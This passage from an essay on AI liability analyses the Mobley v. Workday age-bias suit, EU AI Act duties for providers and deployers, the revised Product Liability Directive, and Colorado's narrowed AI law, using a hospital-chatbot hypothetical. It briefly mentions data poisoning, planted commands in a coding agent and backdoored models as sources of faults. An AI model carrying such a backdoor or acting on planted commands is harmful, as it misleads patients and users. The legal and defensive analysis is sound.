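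Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately hurts one group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Workday was anyone's agent or that its software was biased.

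In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, who could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard. The applicants' shared injury is losing the chance to compete on an equal footing, so they don't each have to show they would have got the job. The group could be enormous, since Workday put the number of rejected applications at 1.1 billion, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

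The court has since rejected several of Workday's attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin held that applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, as HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This appears to be the latest ruling.

A June order may matter more for other suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that an employer broke the law. The judge also let the plaintiffs rely on California law for applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. But she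 dismissed a claim about discrimination against an Asian American applicant and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

The plaintiffs still have to prove nearly all of their case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November to break up the age group and to refuse to certify further groups. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who have joined. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday adds that recruiters make the final decisions, and that a court could therefore judge only job by job whether the company had acted as an agent.

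Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm. Most applications end in rejection or silence even without a biased tool, so the comparison would have to include how often older and younger applicants succeeded at both kinds of employer. For the same reason, the plaintiffs' own rejections can't prove that the software caused them. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

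### Evidence about training and testing

To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need success rates for each age group. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 200 of 1,000 who are older. This gap could arise even if the tool treats both groups identically, passing 40 per cent of applicants for one job and 10 per cent for another, if two thirds of the younger applicants but only one third of the older ones choose the easier job. An expert therefore has to compare applicants for the same job. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert hasn't analysed age at all because the data from the company doesn't contain it.

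A tool can treat older people differently without having their birth dates. Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from a historically Black college for men, so it reveals his approximate age and likely race. The hospital risk score likewise produced a racial disparity without using race.

The tools' training data would also matter. A May 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes two of the tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports a grade from "strong" to "low". According to the complaint, Workday Assessment Connector detects which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends similar ones less often. If so, it would be trained to reproduce any past discrimination by the employer. For Candidate Skills Match, an expert would instead examine whether the grades reflect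 skills that the job requires.

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs the test data in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results for legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh notes that the ruling also covers the testing code and results.

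One argument for this rule is that companies will test more freely if opponents can't use the results against them. But it also lets a company withhold the best evidence of bias by running its tests through its lawyers. Workday would normally have to give up the protection to use favourable tests in its defence.

The plaintiffs couldn't get the applicants' records from Workday either. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give employers ownership of that data, so the judge held that Workday didn't control it. The plaintiffs can demand the records from the employers, but they would have to approach hundreds of companies. According to another document from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 and hadn't yet sent a demand to anyone on it. The plaintiffs may therefore be partly responsible for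 the gap in the evidence.

An employer could test the software with pairs of invented applications that differ only in graduation year, if its contract allowed it. Applicants can't run this test because they never see the grades the software gives them.

The table compares the evidence in the five disputes.

| Case | What the court required | Evidence that matters | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
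| Munich publishers | Correct output, for claims that damage a reputation | The summary and the pages it cites | Anyone who saved the search results |
| Air Canada | Reasonable care to make answers accurate | The chat, the fare policy and the airline's checks | The passenger and the airline |
| Walters | Reasonable precautions and warnings | OpenAI's work on errors; whether the reader believed the claim | OpenAI and the journalist |
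| Chinese student | Reasonable precautions and warnings | The provider's safeguards; the student's loss | The provider and the student |
| Mobley | Not yet decided | Success rates by group for each job; bias tests; training data | Employers and Workday |

A false statement is visible in a model's output, so the publishers didn't need to know how Google had trained its model. A rejected applicant, however, sees only one decision, which isn't enough to reveal discrimination.

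Evidence about training matters more when a court requires developers to take reasonable precautions. Walters couldn't say what OpenAI should have done differently. Someone in his position today could point to published methods for training models to decline to answer when they are unsure, and ask whether the developer had tried them and what it had measured, information the developer would hold. Such training also makes models decline some questions they would have answered correctly, so a court would have to decide how much usefulness a reasonable developer should give up.

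### The case for holding the deployer liable

In their essay, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, and bound by contracts an employee signed in its name. If using AI released it from these duties, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. They also argue that a company shouldn't be able to choose which of its chatbot's promises to honour.

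The proposal is convenient for the person harmed, who usually knows which airline or hospital gave the bad answer but not whose model produced it. It also puts pressure on the organisation that decides whether to use AI for a task. Schneier and Sanders would welcome a ruling that forced Google to make harmful errors extremely rare. They estimate that its Overviews produce 16,000 mistaken summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an Overview, so the real number is lower, though it must still be very large.

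The comparison with employees doesn't settle how strict the rule should be. Under American defamation law, a publisher isn't liable for a human writer's false sentence unless the person it harms shows at least negligence. Treating AI like an employee could therefore lead to the result in the Walters case as easily as to the one in Munich.

A very strict rule could also make systems less useful. TCI Rechtsanwälte asks how Google could prevent false accusations that nobody has reported yet. The safest way would be to stop its AI from writing anything negative about a person or company, but then it couldn't warn a user that a suspicious email is probably a fraud. A duty to check each accusation against its sources would be less drastic, and the Munich court considered such a check feasible. That check might well have caught the error about the publishers, since none of the linked pages supported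 the connection.

The more basic objection is that a deployer often can't find or correct the fault. In the Workday hearing's hypothetical, the supplier knows that its tool excludes certain graduates, but the employers don't. If only deployers were liable, the employers would pay damages and the supplier would have little reason to fix the tool. Schneier and Sanders could answer that employers would demand better tools, or contracts that make the supplier repay them. Large companies can probably negotiate such contracts, but a small hospital buying a standard chatbot may have to accept the supplier's terms.

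Even with a good contract, the hospital would have to prove where the fault arose before it could recover its money. If a wrong answer about two medicines harms a patient, the software firm can blame the model, and the model company can blame the firm's instructions. The hospital has the conversation but not the training data or the developers' test results. The applicants suing Workday have a similar problem, because they can't see the scores behind their rejections.

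## Dividing duties between developers and deployers: the European Union's rules and the alternatives

Courts decide who was responsible only after harm is done, and the injured person often can't get the evidence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead assigns duties in advance according to each company's role. Most fall on the provider, the EU's term for the developer, and fewer on the deployer.

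The strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, along with AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A chatbot that only handles a hospital's appointments is not high-risk. One that the software firm intends to advise individual patients about their medicines would probably count as medical-device software, and it would be high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A chatbot that isn't high-risk must still make clear to patients that they are talking to an AI, but the Act's high-risk rules on data, accuracy and poisoning don't apply to it.

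### What the AI Act asks of each company

*Article 10* of the EU's amended AI Act requires the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must consider where the data came from, what is missing, and whether biases could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Under this rule, the developer of the hospital risk score would have had to defend using cost as a measure of need.

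To find bias, a company may need records of people's ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, allows all providers and deployers to use such records for this purpose if no other data will do. They must secure the records, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The hospital may now test its own chatbot this way, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

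Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't mention hallucination, so a provider could declare the share of questions its system answers correctly but omit its hallucination rate.

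The model company has separate duties because it supplies a "general-purpose AI model", one that can do many kinds of task. It must document its training data, including how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases, and show this to regulators on request. It must also publish a summary of the training content and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. The Act requires this information but sets no limit on how biased or inaccurate the model may be.

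Models that pose a "systemic risk" must also meet security requirements, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The developer of a smaller model would not normally have to meet these requirements, although the 250-document experiment showed that smaller models are not necessarily harder to poison.

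Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists them: follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the quality of their input data, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it poses a risk. *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers before using such a system.

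A deployer can become a provider. Under *Article 25*, this happens if a company

- puts its own name on a high-risk system,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital bought a chatbot for appointments and then set it to advise patients about medicines, the hospital could take on all the provider's duties without having built anything. The software firm would have to give the hospital technical documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. However, the firm owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which it could do in its standard terms.

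The software firm also depends on others for information. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The 2026 amendment added AI models to this rule and introduced fines for breaking it. The Act's roles may still not fit every product. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates fine-tuners and integrators from model providers and deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) points out that supply chains are often more complex than the Act's categories and change more quickly.

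### Which duties apply now

The Act takes effect in stages. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows the position after the 2026 amendment.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models and inform firms that build on them | Model company | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
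| Make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI | Software firm | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk dates apply to Articles 10, 15, 25 and 26, so the software firm can't yet rely on Article 25 to get information from its supplier. It can instead use the general-purpose rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

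Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns, including some that would correct a fault. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

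### Liability without fault

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate injured patients. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date from 9 December. Older products remain under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

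The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings are part of that assessment. In the Walters case, OpenAI escaped liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions, but under these rules that alone would not be enough.

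The software firm is liable as the manufacturer. If the model was defective, the model company is also liable, as the maker of a component, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, but it isn't liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. The hospital isn't liable under the directive merely for using the chatbot, although it could be if it put its name on the product and presented itself as the maker. The hospital may still owe the patient compensation under national law.

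If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can rebut these presumptions.

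These rules also help anyone who has legally taken over the patient's claim, such as a hospital that compensated the patient and acquired the claim under national law or a contract. The hospital wouldn't need to prove whether the fault came from the model or the software firm's instructions, because the firm is liable for both.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a lost job opportunity, so neither the Munich publishers nor the applicants suing Workday could have used it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including claims against deployers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

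### The hospital chatbot under both laws

Suppose the chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, and the combination injures the patient. Suppose also that the chatbot is high-risk and both laws fully apply.

If someone planted the claim on the web, the AI Act would require the software firm to have taken appropriate measures against poisoning. The firm can't search the model company's corpus, so it would have to rely on the information it obtained under their agreement. The directive protects the patient more directly, because the companies can't reduce their liability by blaming a third party such as the attacker.

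A model company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This argument might work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. It would be less convincing for a plain falsehood about medicines, because checking answers against a medical database, as Alber and colleagues did, might have exposed the falsehood. If the company keeps control of the model after launch, it has to show that the defect remained undiscoverable until that control ended.

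If the answer was wrong because the training data came mostly from younger patients, Article 10 matters more. The software firm should have examined whether the data suited the hospital's patients, though it may know little about the data behind the model. The injured patient doesn't have to prove bias, because an unsafe answer is enough. But if the chatbot gives less helpful answers to people who write in a dialect, and nobody is injured, they have no claim under the directive. They would have to use discrimination law and compare many answers, which is much easier for the hospital than for a patient.

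If the error were simply a hallucination, the AI Act would require the firm to have achieved and declared an appropriate level of accuracy, and the hospital to have followed the instructions and monitored the system. One false answer wouldn't necessarily mean that either had breached its duty. Under the directive, the companies could hardly argue that hallucination was undiscoverable. They could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time, though patients might reasonably expect more from a hospital's advice on medicines than from a general chatbot.

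The companies might also argue that they supplied information and not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim against the Austrian publisher Krone, holding that a harmful health tip didn't make its printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. The patient could reply that generating answers is the chatbot's function, so an unsafe answer is a failure of the software itself. Courts will have to settle this, and the outcome matters for all three faults.

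### Colorado and Congress

Like the EU's AI Act, Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave duties to both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

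Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers must tell deployers about the software's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as they know, the kinds of data that trained it. Deployers must tell people that they use the software. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected.

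People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law requires courts to divide liability according to each company's fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70 per cent at fault. The developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000, unless existing law makes each liable for the whole sum. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the $70,000. Under the EU directive, if one of two liable companies were bankrupt, a patient with a claim could collect the full sum from the other.

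The Colorado law would do little for the hospital's patients. It exempts chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit that use. Health-care providers in Colorado that are covered by federal health-privacy law are also exempt from most of the state law's duties, except in employment decisions.

Two US federal bills would divide liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, and would hold deployers liable mainly if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical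 information. Neither bill appears to have become law.

The Trump administration is also trying to limit state AI laws. GLACIS (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order, a Justice Department litigation task force and a White House proposal from March 2026. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had done so by June. But federal pressure can influence states without an override. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat to the same concerns about overregulation that lay behind the administration's efforts and the EU's delay.

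### Knowledge, contracts and control

Developers have the training data, choose what training rewards and know which tests they ran. When they repair a model, every customer can benefit. These are strong reasons to give developers most of the duties, but they may not know what their customers use the model for.

Deployers choose how a system is used and can check its results in context. But as the hospital risk score case showed, seeing the results more clearly helps little unless someone is assigned to compare them across patients.

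A contract can undo the way a law divides responsibility, especially when a small hospital has to accept a large supplier's terms. Colorado's law voids clauses that make one company pay for another's part in discrimination. The EU directive prevents companies from limiting what they owe the patient, but lets them agree among themselves who ultimately pays. A customer can even agree not to recover money from a small software supplier. This protects start-ups from ruinous claims but gives them less reason to prevent defects.

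Open-weight developers object that they can't repair or withdraw a copy on someone else's computer. Exemptions in both EU laws partly address this objection. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A software firm that sells a product built on such a model is still liable for the model's defects, and may have nobody to recover the compensation from.

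The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and a manufacturer that keeps control stays responsible for defects that arise after release. As an unwelcome result, a commercial developer that sent updates to people who download its models, as the Apertus team does, might take on more liability than a competitor that published its weights and did nothing further.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for faults. Colorado's new law requires them to disclose known limitations, so a developer that never tests for dialect bias has none to disclose. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the 2024 law required developers to report discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them. That law also required them to take care to prevent discrimination. Ignorance helps a developer less under the EU directive, because the directive's scientific-knowledge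 defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. A developer might still avoid tests whose results a court could order it to disclose. The AI Act reduces that temptation for high-risk systems by requiring an examination for bias.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The legal rule matters here because patients don't negotiate with model companies, and a hospital can't set a fair price for a risk it can't measure. If everyone could bargain easily and knew the risks, contracts might produce the same result under any legal rule.

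Suppose a precaution costs the model company *C* and protects *n* deployers, and each deployer could get the same protection for *c*. The model company is the cheaper preventer if

*C*/*n* < *c*

The developer can usually prevent poisoned claims in pretraining data most cheaply. If screening a corpus costs €3 million and 1,000 organisations use the model, the cost is €3,000 each. A hospital using the model couldn't screen the corpus at any price. For a coding agent with a planted command, the deployer can be the cheaper preventer, because it can block the command more easily than the developer can find and remove the backdoor. Sometimes a third party could prevent the harm most cheaply. Safer default settings in WordPress might stop many planted comments, but neither EU law makes WordPress responsible for a poisoned model.

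Deployers may be better at finding bias, and developers at correcting it. The hospital can run a paired dialect test on its chatbot, and it knows which differences matter to its patients, but only someone who can retrain or edit the model can correct them. With the hospital risk score, too, the evidence was in the hospital's records, but the correction had to come from the developer. The cheapest arrangement is for deployers to test and developers to repair. The AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems, but the deployer's general duty to monitor doesn't clearly require testing for bias.

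For hallucination, the answer depends on how harmful an error is in a particular use. The table uses the same 1,000 biomedical questions as the comparison of training methods. It assumes that a pharmacist answers every question the chatbot declines, without mistakes and at €4 a question.

| Arrangement | Questions for the pharmacist | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with KARL | 328 | €1,312 | 95 |
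| More cautious chatbot, trained with three rewards | 570 | €2,280 | 40 |
| Pharmacist answers everything | 1,000 | €4,000 | 0 |

Switching to the more cautious chatbot prevents 55 errors for €968, or about €18 each. Having the pharmacist answer everything prevents the other 40 for €1,720, or €43 each. If an average error does €30 worth of harm, the hospital should choose the cautious chatbot. If it does €500 worth, as a wrong answer about medicines easily could, the pharmacist should answer everything. For questions about parking, even switching to the cautious chatbot probably isn't worth the money.

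The rule places much of the cost of hallucination on the hospital because the hospital can best make this choice. But if the developer conceals the error rate or offers only a model that guesses, the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply than the hospital can.

Courts would have trouble applying the rule to individual injuries, because the same wrong answer about two medicines could come from any of the three faults. The patient avoids this problem because the directive makes each liable company responsible for the full amount. The companies must then divide the cost under national law. The directive's disclosure rules help the injured person, but they don't expressly help a software firm that has paid and wants to recover money from the model company. The firm would be wise to negotiate a contractual right to the model company's test results and data records before anyone is injured.
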